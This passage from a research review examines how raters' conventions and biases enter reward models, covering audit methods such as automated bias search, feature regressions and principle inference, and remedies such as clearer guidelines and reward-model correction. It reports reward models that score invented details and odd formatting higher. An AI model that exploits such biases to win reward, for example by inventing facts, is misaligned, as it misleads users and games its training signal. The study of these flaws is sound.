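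In PRISM, the most important feature was which model had written each reply. The reward models were not given the models' names but could apparently recognise their styles, and they ranked the 21 models much as users did (a correlation above 0.8). They had learned that replies in certain styles tend to win, and they memorised the exceptions they trained on. When a reply from a generally popular model lost, reward models that had trained on the pair did only moderately worse than usual, while those that had not did much worse.

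Users may have had good reasons to prefer those models, so their preference is not necessarily a convention. But a reward model that has learned to favour a popular model's style will also favour a poor answer in that style.

In Community Alignment, leaving one group of users out of the training data made the reward models much worse at predicting that group's choices. The group was the roughly 14% of users who had no more than a secondary education. It stood out because nearly all of its members came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had run to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or in the topics it discussed. The reward models had no information about schooling or recruitment, so they must have picked up the difference from the users' prompts and choices.

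This is the closest research on reward models has come to finding the influence of a particular pool. The cause is uncertain because schooling and recruitment wave almost coincide. Only about 15 people in the sample had the same limited schooling but came from the first wave, too few for a useful comparison. People in the second wave may have had different preferences from the start, or the way the creators recruited and briefed them may have changed their answers. Either way, reviewers had not spent weeks correcting the group, so the result is not evidence of a convention learned on the job.

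The measure would also miss a convention that nearly the whole pool shares. If all but one rater mark down correct doses, reward models can learn the rule from the raters in the training data and correctly predict the labels of those left out. For these raters, TM and TG might be 0.95 and 0.93, giving a CM of 0.02. For the one rater who still accepts correct doses, they might be 0.80 and 0.10, giving a CM of 0.70. A developer who treated high memorization as a sign of bad data would remove that rater and keep the convention.

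The reward models predicted unseen choices well when people preferred the longer or more compliant reply, but had to memorize many cases in which people preferred a short reply or a refusal. They also memorized pairs in which one reply had won by a wide margin, although Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model should memorize close calls instead. The training method partly explains this result in PRISM, because the formula required a bigger gap in score where users had reported a bigger difference. The formula for Community Alignment had no such term, but the result was similar there, with margins estimated from how other users had answered the same prompt.

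The weight given to wide margins matters when pools of raters differ in how firmly they judge, as the two companies' raters did in HelpSteer3-Preference. If a company teaches its raters to be decisive, its conventions may influence the reward model more than those of a company that teaches caution, even if both supply the same number of labels.

### Whether small models are a good guide

Most of these experiments used models that were small even for their time. Verhoeven and colleagues used one with a billion parameters and adjusted only about 2% of them during training. Their reward models predicted 63% of choices correctly in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. Developers who stop training when that accuracy peaks would probably see less memorization, but adjusting all the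 parameters usually increases it.

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated part of the work on PRISM with a model three times as large. It memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen people, and the ranking of important features was almost the same. They had fewer training runs for this check and draw no conclusions about models with more than ten billion parameters. Even for the small model, each pair was missing from only five runs, so the estimates for single pairs are noisy. Their results are also associations, because they did not change a feature of the data and measure the effect on the reward model, whereas Zhang and colleagues did this with lists.

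The larger T5 model was less sensitive to instruction bias, but this benefit may not extend to the conventions a reward model learns from raters. A reading question has a correct answer that does not depend on how a worker phrased it, and a larger model can often find that answer using its earlier training. A reward model is trained to predict the raters' choice itself. If the raters reject every dose, a larger model still lowers its loss by predicting the rejection, even if it can identify the dose as correct. Greater size should therefore make a reward model less sensitive to accidents of wording but not to a convention, and may help it learn a convention that depends on subtle features. Nobody has tested this directly by training reward models of several sizes on labels from a pool with a known convention.

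### Training on different people's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate chatbots on ratings from different social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each read five replies to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They used the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison and repeated the training on seven language models. On emotional awareness, chatbots trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and chatbots trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, chatbots trained on women's ratings scored 3.4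 points better than those trained on men's.

So the choice of raters can change a chatbot's behaviour even when the procedure stays the same. Part of the difference may come from the replies each group happened to see, since the average reply had only about three raters. Raters within each group also didn't share a reading of "toxic", and their agreement was only between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A pool that reviewers had coached for weeks would give more uniform labels and might affect a chatbot's behaviour more. Ali and colleagues also trained the chatbots directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model, so their experiment can't show what a reward model would have learned.

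*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the missing link because it taught people a rule. Participants compared pairs of short routes in a simple computer game, where a delivery vehicle crosses a grid, losing points as it moves and gaining them for reaching its destination. They all learned the same scoring system, and so knew the vehicle's goal, but they learned different ways to choose between routes.

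The researchers randomly assigned participants, ten per condition, to learn one of two rules or neither. Under the first rule, the better route is the one that collected more points along the way, and under the second, it is the one that shows better decisions. These rules can conflict. For example, winning the lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs.

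After either kind of training, participants followed the rule they had learned significantly more closely than untrained participants did. The researchers then used an algorithm to infer the game's scoring system from the labels alone, and checked how well a vehicle would play if it followed the result. Labels from people trained to judge decisions led to near-perfect play more often than labels from the untrained group. Labels from people trained to count points led to worse play, which the researchers attribute to a technical difficulty in recovering scores from that kind of choice. A short course therefore led two groups with the same goal to label differently, and this changed what the algorithm learned.

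In a follow-up, participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in a new game with a spaceship and a different scoring system. Those who had learned to count points carried the habit over to the new game, but those who had learned to judge decisions did not measurably do so. The decision group reported more trouble concentrating, and untrained people already tended to judge by decisions, so training had less room to increase that tendency. A convention that is easy to apply may therefore spread to new kinds of items more readily than one that takes thought.

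Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people per condition, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards counting points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote a question to direct attention to how well the vehicle was placed at the end, but it shifted people significantly towards judging the decisions. Developers who reword their guidelines could likewise lead raters to follow a rule the developers did not intend.

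These groups were very small, and the researchers taught the rules openly, whereas a rater may have to infer a convention from corrections. The researchers also wanted labels that suited their algorithm, so they measured whether a shared rule helped it recover the right scores. To test a harmful convention, they would have to use a rule that departs from what the developer wants and measure how much of the departure the reward model reproduces.

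### An experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have led raters of chatbot answers to adopt a convention and then trained reward models on their labels. Such a study could extend the two-pool test outlined earlier, in which reviewers object to correct doses in one pool and accept them in the other. Raters in the same pool influence each other, so two large pools would amount to only two observations. Twelve pools of 20 people, six with each kind of reviewer, would show how much pools differ by chance.

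After several weeks, each pool would label the same 10,000 ordinary preference pairs, or 500 per person. In a few hundred of these pairs, only one answer would happen to include a dose. The researchers would train several reward models of at least two sizes on each pool's labels, then test them on new pairs in which the answers are identical except for the dose. The raters and people from outside the project would judge the same test pairs.

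Suppose the raters whose reviewers objected to doses choose the answer without a dose in 80% of the test pairs, while the other raters choose it in 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fully reproduced the first group's preference would score the answer without a dose about 1.4 points higher than the answer with one. A model trained on the second group's labels would score the two answers equally. If the first model scored the answer without a dose only 0.7 points higher, it would have learned half of the convention.

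If there were no gap, the researchers could investigate why by training another reward model after applying the dose rule mechanically to the labels, much as Zhang and colleagues did with lists. If that model learned the rule, the raters had probably applied it too unevenly for the first model to learn. If it did not, the training pairs probably contained too few doses.

The reviewers could also limit their corrections to painkillers. The test pairs would then include antibiotics, and perhaps an unrelated quantity such as the right tyre pressure for a car. If the raters still accepted doses of antibiotics but the reward model penalised them, the model would have extended the convention further than the raters did. The raters should learn the purpose of the study at the end, so that they do not apply the rule in their next job.

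## Audits of finished reward models and chatbots

People outside a company can rarely question its raters or read the reviewers' corrections, but they may be able to get hold of a reward model, a set of preference pairs or a chatbot. An auditor can use any of these to infer rules that nobody wrote down. Language models now do much of the searching by proposing possible rules, which researchers test on thousands of answers. This method works well for finding out that a rule exists, but it is much harder to tell from the finished product whether a pool of raters developed the rule at work.

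### Editing answers to expose a bias

Someone who suspects a rule about doses can score a medical answer, delete the dose and score it again. The harder part is thinking of the rule in the first place. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated both parts:

1. A language model writes user prompts on a chosen topic, such as requests for a how-to guide.
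2. Several chatbots answer the prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then looks at answers and scores together and proposes features that the high-scoring answers seem to share.
3. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible.
4. The researchers' program keeps the features that the reward model favours most and an AI judge favours least, asks for variations on them and tests again.
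5. The survivors face new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting.

A feature counts as a bias if adding it to an answer raises the average score, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the answer with the feature less than half the time.

The researchers tried this on Skywork-V2-8B, an openly available reward model that ranked first at the time on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of its 20 topics, and 10 passed the final test. The oddest was a preference for answers with three spaces between words. This candidate came from a single answer that contained a typo. The language model first proposed spelling mistakes, which lowered the score. It then proposed repeated words, which lowered the score further, and then extra spaces, which raised it.

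A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. One candidate feature was an unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers then tested invented details in general and found that they raised an answer's score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size means a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge chose the answers with invented details only 16% of the time.

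Raters are unlikely to have agreed on triple spacing, so that bias is probably an accident of training. They could more easily have taught the model to score invented details higher, since a rater who can't check a fact may reward an answer that sounds well informed. But Skywork used both people and AI to curate its training data, so the bias toward invented details need not have come from people.

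This method can only find disagreements between the reward model and the judge. If the judge, Claude, also preferred answers without doses, a rule against giving doses would never count as a bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they found are plainly undesirable to people too. This argument is convincing for triple spaces but less so for a word like "harmful", which the judge may use in its own way. For such words, people who have never worked as raters would be a better comparison.

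A bias can also be confined to one kind of question. Skywork's model favoured bold text across a broad mixture of prompts, but lists only when users wanted a how-to guide. An auditor who searched for a dose rule with general prompts might therefore find nothing. Rare features are also easy to miss. When the researchers planted known biases, the language model proposed the right feature most often if many of the sampled answers had it and many lacked it. Some biases may never reach a chatbot, because training can't reinforce a feature, such as triple spaces, that the chatbot never writes.

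### One reward model before and after a dataset

A bias confirmed in a reward model may come from the language model it was built on or from any of several training datasets. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) narrowed down the source by comparing two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three datasets covering tasks such as summarising, and the other on the same three plus Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness.

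GPT-4 Turbo marked every dialogue in Anthropic's dataset for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two "target" features, which the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted a regression:

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of the imprints of the features present

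The imprint of a feature is how many points it adds to the reward score when the other features stay the same. On a scale from about −8 to 6, harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second model differed in being trained on Anthropic's data, so these changes are fairly good evidence that the data changed what the model rewarded.

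However, GPT-4 Turbo decided which answers were marked harmless for the regression, and an auditor with a fixed list of features can find only the rules on that list. Suppose the raters had treated every dose as harmful and GPT-4 Turbo had not. Two answers that differed only in a dose would have had identical marks on all 19 features, and the regression could not have attributed the difference in their scores to any of them.

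Revel and colleagues also found that in 26% of pairs, the second model gave the higher score to the answer the raters had rejected, including 8% where the first model had agreed with the raters. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 34% of the time on pairs where both models disagreed with them, compared with 86% where both models agreed with them. The researchers conclude that the AI systems share an interpretation of "helpful" and "harmless" that sometimes differs from the human labels.

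A raters' convention is more likely to be among the 74% of pairs where the model and the raters agree than among those disputed pairs. A reward model should easily learn a rule that nearly every rater follows. Careless or contradictory labels are harder to learn, and Revel and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to ambiguous entries in the dataset. An auditor looking for errors would skip the pairs without disagreement, and so would probably miss a convention.

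### Inferring rules from the labels

Many preference datasets are public, so an auditor can also skip the reward model and study the raters' choices directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that takes such choices and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them. This reverses constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback according to written principles.

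The algorithm gives a language model one pair at a time, along with the person's choice, and the model generates principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to many pairs, marking which answer it favours or that it doesn't apply. Principles that match people's choices more often than they contradict them go into the final list, with the most useful first.

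Findeis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 30 pairs they had labelled by three arbitrary rules, including preferences for cats over dogs and for lemon over raspberry ice cream. It often recovered something close to those rules. For a harder test, they reversed real people's choices from a dataset called AlpacaEval. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time on its own, and 66% of the time when given principles inferred from 65 other pairs.

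The second result is encouraging for finding conventions, because a language model might not adopt those unprompted either. The method is least informative when raters judge as the model already would, because a list of principles then hardly improves the model's predictions, whether or not the list is right.

In about 13,000 pairs of answers from three datasets, some principles matched most of people's choices in every dataset. Choosing the answer with a numbered list matched people's choices in 73% of the AlpacaEval pairs where the principle applied, 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. Other principles matched most choices in one dataset but not in another. For example, preferring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena.

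By default, the algorithm discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. This keeps the list general, but it would also remove a rule about doses if that rule applied to only 2% or 3% of pairs. Different lists can also fit the same data equally well. If answers that leave out the dose usually tell the user to see a doctor, then "reject answers that name a dose" and "prefer answers that recommend a doctor" predict nearly the same choices. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't establish which principles people actually used.

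Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derive possible reasons for raters' choices from the answers themselves instead of guessing them in advance. They convert each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. A language model names each feature based on pairs where it is strong, and the researchers drop names that fail to predict the feature on new pairs. They use the human choices only after this, in a regression that estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

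The steps before the regression show which preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. If no pair in a dataset compares an answer that gives a dose with one that doesn't, the labels can't reveal a rule about doses, however firmly the raters hold it.

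Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. Among 5,000 Community Alignment pairs with written explanations of the choice, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. As with Lumley's essay raters, a stated reason may come after the decision, so a match doesn't prove that the feature caused the choice.

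Many preferences differed between datasets. A flippant joke raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's dataset. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, often because users preferred an answer with unsafe content. No reviewer corrects Chatbot Arena's users, so a dataset can contain a strong shared preference without any of the pressures that act on paid raters.

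An auditor can name a feature correctly and still misread why raters disliked it. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. An auditor who saw only the size of the effect could mistake it for indifference to the environment or a rule against preaching, though three-quarters of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark sustainability down where it is relevant, which would be a rule that none of the participants held.

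Community Alignment also records who made each choice, so an auditor can see how widely people share a preference. On average, participants strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% leaned the other way. A convention that had spread throughout a pool of raters would instead produce a strong average effect with little variation between raters. A preference that most raters already had when they joined would produce the same pattern, so low variation can help an auditor decide what to investigate but can't establish the cause.

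### Shortcuts in a benchmark

Language models often give features vague names. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have the model write each suspected pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether an answer has more than 300 words. A computer can then apply the pattern to every text without interpretation. The method keeps a pattern only if it predicts the label in two separate parts of the data.

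They ran this search on RewardBench 2 and found many patterns that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the stated outcome when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a ratio of 1 would mean no connection.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Words of apology | Preferred | 25.5 |
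| Safety | Numbers | Rejected | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |

Raters who objected to doses would produce a pattern much like the second row, but in a safety benchmark the likelier explanation is that the bad answers to dangerous requests give numbered instructions or exact quantities. Apologies may be legitimate evidence too, since the right response to a dangerous request is often a polite refusal. The phrase in the mathematics row is harder to justify, and may be a habit of one model that happened to supply many of the correct answers.

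Finding a pattern in a dataset also doesn't show that a model relies on that pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for reliance in ordinary text classifiers by having a language model edit the pattern out and checking whether the classifier's prediction changed. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. On film reviews, they tested 13 patterns strongly associated with positive or negative labels, and removing them had almost no effect.

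They did not take this further step with RewardBench 2, so their work does not show which reward models use these shortcuts. They also did not connect any pattern to a group of raters. Still, a reward model may score higher on a benchmark with such patterns if it has the same ones. Skywork's model led the ranking yet preferred triple spaces, so a high score is weak evidence that a reward model has no strange rules.

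### Why chatbots overuse words like "delve"

The most familiar audit of a chatbot's habits began when readers noticed that words like "delve" and "intricate" had become common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT used more than human authors did and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. Some commentators suspected that companies had hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is more common in everyday English, and that the chatbots had learned the raters' dialect.

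Juzek and Ward looked for the words in a collection of English from different countries and found no variety in which they were especially common. The collection has only about a million words for most varieties, so it gives little evidence about rare words. They did find a hint that later training was involved. The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones, while the base version, which had no fine-tuning or human feedback, predicted them slightly worse.

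They then asked 201 people in India to choose between paired abstracts, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. The 607 ratings left after exclusions showed no significant preference overall (p = 0.174). Participants were about eight percentage points less likely to choose an abstract if it had "delve" in its first sentence. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words slightly more often, but the difference could easily be chance. Some participants may already have associated "delve" with AI. The abstracts with the overused words may also have been worse, because the researchers had made ChatGPT include words that didn't always suit the content.

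For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of Llama 3.2 and had each write the rest. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the Instruct version was trained further, including on human preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the human-written originals.

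To see whether people like such words, the researchers had the Instruct version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of notes. They discarded every abstract containing "delve" or any of the other 20 words from their first study, because people might recognise these as signs of AI. From the rest, they made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that set the Instruct version apart and the other with few.

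The researchers recruited 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them from Africa, because technology companies often hire raters there. After exclusions for inattention, haste and unfinished work, 213 people and 4,039 ratings remained. Of these ratings, 52.4% favoured the abstracts with more of the words, a significant result on the researchers' main test (p < 0.01).

That test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but their reported result from it compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. By the model's figures, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in eight. The preference may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

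The preference is also very small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% share corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. Training about as strong as picking the best of 16 answers would make the favoured kind of abstract only about 1.2 times as common relative to the other kind, whereas "nuanced" became 84 times as common. Stronger training would amplify the preference more, and Meta's raters may have had a stronger preference to begin with. But the explanation fits "nuanced" especially badly, because participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

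Besides human feedback, the Instruct version of Llama had extra training on following instructions, using tools and avoiding unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward say that none of these is known to cause overuse of words, but comparing the two versions can't rule them out as causes. OpenAssistant's two reward models make a cleaner comparison, because their training differs by a single known dataset.

Even if human feedback is the cause, the experiment is not evidence of an in-group convention. As far as anyone knows, the participants had never worked for Meta, and they had no guidelines to interpret and no reviewer to satisfy. They either arrived with whatever preference they showed or formed it while reading. Juzek and Ward suggest several sources, including age, region, dialect and the task itself, since people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If skimming is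 the reason, removing the hastiest participants may have weakened the effect, because paid raters under time pressure would have read more like the excluded participants.

### Tracing a bias to a pool

To connect a bias in a finished model with something raters learned at work, an auditor would need judgments from several moments and several groups. Suppose a reward model prefers the answer without a dose in 70% of pairs that are otherwise identical. The same pairs could go to the raters in their first week, to the same people after ten weeks, and to similar people who have never rated for the project. The percentages below are invented, and give the share that choose the answer without the dose:

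| Source of the bias | Raters in week 1 | Same raters in week 10 | People outside the project | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference from before the job | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A convention learned on the job | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| An accident of training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

An audit of the reward model alone can't settle the matter, because the model looks the same in every row. The week-10 group should include anyone who has left the project since week 1.

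The second row also fits a rule the developer wrote into the guidelines, so an auditor would need the dated guidelines and corrections as well. If the later labels caused the bias, a second reward model trained only on the first week's labels should show no preference about doses.

For the overused words, Juzek and Ward supply an estimate for people outside the project (52.4%) and a rough equivalent of the last column. Nobody outside Meta can fill in the columns for the raters, because that would take dated labels with a code for each rater. Such codes are useful even by themselves, and they helped Verhoeven and colleagues link one wave of recruitment to choices that reward models predicted badly.

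## Tests of remedies

A developer who suspects that raters share an unwanted convention can rewrite the guidelines, change the raters, correct the reward model after training, or replace the ratings with written rules. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies for other purposes, such as raising accuracy or reducing unsafe answers. A remedy can succeed by those measures and still leave the convention in place or replace it with another.

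### Clearer rules and higher pay

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free. They randomly gave each person one of three sets of instructions. The first was a general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. The second was a set of specific rules: no steps, a doorstep at most 2 cm high, and a handrail on any ramp. The third was an incomplete version of these rules that allowed a "small" doorstep and didn't mention handrails.

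| Instructions | Accuracy | Said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rules | 85.6% | 56% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 40% |
| General standard | 74.9% | 43% |

Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. The bonus raised overall accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, but the gain was statistically significant only among people with the specific rules, who reached 86.7%. The others had never seen the rule about handrails, so trying harder could not help them apply it.

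"Accuracy" here means agreement with one of the researchers, who had labelled the photographs by the specific rules. A participant who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail was therefore counted as wrong, even if most wheelchair users could get up it alone. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that people with the rules still made mistakes, that differing interpretations are undesirable in accessibility, and that the rules came from German building codes. These are good reasons to want people to follow the rules, but only a test with wheelchair users at the entrances could show how well the rules predict whether they can get in.

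The experiment is therefore good evidence that specific rules bring raters closer to the designer's standard. If that standard is sound, a convention may disappear. For example, raters would have a reason to stop marking doses down if the guidelines said that a correct dose is not harmful. But if the guidelines defined any dose as harmful, the convention would become official, and a bonus for correct answers would pay raters to follow it.

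Vague instructions carry a different risk. Laux and colleagues suggest that raters given only a general standard may turn it into a simpler private rule, such as "every picture of a bleeding person shows violence". Raters who do this alone will disagree with one another, but those who share reviewers or a chat room may settle on the same rule.

### One standard or many opinions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that a project should decide in advance whether it wants raters' own views. With prescriptive guidelines, the project writes down one standard for all raters to apply, while with descriptive guidelines it invites them to answer for themselves, as in a survey. They think that if a project doesn't decide, its data will neither record raters' beliefs nor consistently reflect a single one.

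Researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What raters received | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

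Telling people to apply criteria had no visible effect without detailed guidelines. The low figure for personal feeling also suggests that outsiders don't share a single ordinary meaning of "hateful" that a project could restore, at least for difficult posts. A comparison with outsiders therefore needs the full distribution of their answers.

Prescriptive guidelines let outsiders read the standard and object to it. But no guidelines cover every case, and raters may still fill the gaps with a convention. Descriptive guidelines avoid imposing a standard, but Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Researchers using them also can't easily tell a real difference of belief from a mistake.

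The choice roughly matches Coyne's distinction between raters who extend the designers' judgment and raters who supply evidence about the community. If a project asked raters for personal opinions and then had reviewers correct them, it would have the drawbacks of both approaches, because the reviewers' standard would shape the data without appearing in the guidelines.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. A developer could then check which guidelines raters cited when they marked a dose as harmful. If most of them cited a rule against "dangerous advice", the developer would know that they were applying that rule too broadly. But the cited guideline may not be the real reason for a rating, as with some of the justifications Lumley's essay raters gave. Some disagreement will also remain however the guidelines are worded. *Quantifying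 the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) calls rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, the main tool for reducing disagreement but says they can't fix inherently ambiguous items. In one of its datasets, all three raters agreed on only 25.9% of items.

### Fresh raters and rotation

Bringing in new reviewers from outside the group can weaken a convention. In the earlier model of audits, reviewers applied the dose convention to 60% of doubtful items, and the share rose because the project promoted new reviewers from the pool. If the project instead replaces a tenth of its reviewers each month with outsiders who use "harmful" in the ordinary sense, the share falls to 54% after one month and 49% after two. At that point, raters would pass more audits by using the ordinary meaning, and the convention would start to break down.

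Bringing in new reviewers works only if they keep their own reading of the guidelines. If the old reviewers train them, they may learn the convention before they correct anyone. Crowd workers can also carry a definition from one client to the next, as one worker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues apparently did. Moving existing staff between teams could spread one convention through the whole pool, as wider contact did in the face-naming games.

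Some of the evidence for rotation concerns fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three people, and their long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

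The raters may have been labelling without much thought, although a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs of identical labels. With three labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 if the labels are equally common and about 1.8 if one makes up 60% of the total and the others 20% each. Either way, a convention should raise agreement, but here it fell. The study documents drift but did not compare raters who rotated with raters who stayed.

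Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing how one person's judgments change with working conditions, in addition to comparing different kinds of people. Such an audit needs the early labels that buyers often discard. New raters make more mistakes, but their first labels are the best record of how they judged before anyone corrected them.

### Gold items from outside the project

Hidden test items could show where the raters depart from ordinary usage if people outside the project, rather than its own researchers, supplied the gold answers. Wong and colleagues proposed a similar check, comparing a crowd with a small trusted group, but did not test it.

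A rule that affects few items barely changes cross-kappa over a whole project, so a developer who suspects that the pool follows the dose rule could test 50 answers that name a correct dose. If outsiders accept 90% of them and the pool accepts 60%, the 30-percentage-point gap is more than four times the standard error of the pool's acceptance rate.

Someone still has to choose the outsiders, and Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that two sets of outside answers could lead to opposite conclusions about the same pool. Paying raters by these items would again push them to match expected answers, since they could learn what outsiders think about doses and keep their other conventions. If the developer has deliberately given a word a special meaning, scoring raters against outside answers would also penalise them for following instructions. Both problems are smaller if the items are used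 only to measure the pool.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Most projects combine several raters' verdicts into one label, which discards the verdict of any rater who resisted a convention. Suppose four out of five raters reject whichever answer names a dose. If the reward model trains on the majority vote, that answer always loses, and training keeps lowering its score. If the model trains on all five votes, the answer loses 80% of the time, and the best fit scores it about 1.4 points below the other answer. Keeping every vote therefore limits the convention's effect but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't help once the fifth rater has left or adopted the convention.

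Modeling each rater separately has experimental support, though for a different purpose. In one study that Röttger and colleagues review, models that learned to predict each rater's labels predicted the combined label better than models trained only on that label. Another approach, called jury learning, predicts how a group with specified characteristics would judge an item. In principle, a developer could specify a group of outsiders, but only if enough outsiders had contributed labels.

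Some disagreement is not worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted one set of contradictory ratings by cause, and only one case (2%) seemed to reflect a real preference that was still forming. In another case, a rater scored a chatbot's word-for-word repetition of the user's prompt 47 once and 1 another time, and the 47 suggests careless reading.

The task format also affects which answers people disagree about. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge the same 720 pairs of answers twice, once by scoring each answer and once by choosing between them. Overall agreement was similar in both formats (a kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices). But people mostly disagreed about different pairs in each format, and individuals gave the same preference both times in only 60% of cases. A dataset that keeps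 every vote therefore also keeps some disagreement caused by the format. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so detailed guidelines might reduce this effect.

### Correcting the reward model

A developer can also leave the labels alone and edit the trained model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five openly available reward models. They started with pairs of texts that differed mainly in one feature, such as the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure". A reward model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, h. The average difference between the two kinds of text gives a direction, p, which the researchers scaled to length 1. They then removed whatever part of h lay along it:

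corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The model computes its score from the corrected numbers, so it can no longer use that direction. The method needs no retraining and few examples, and it worked well on some biases but not on others:

| Bias | Before correction | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | All five models had a bias, but in different directions | Much smaller |
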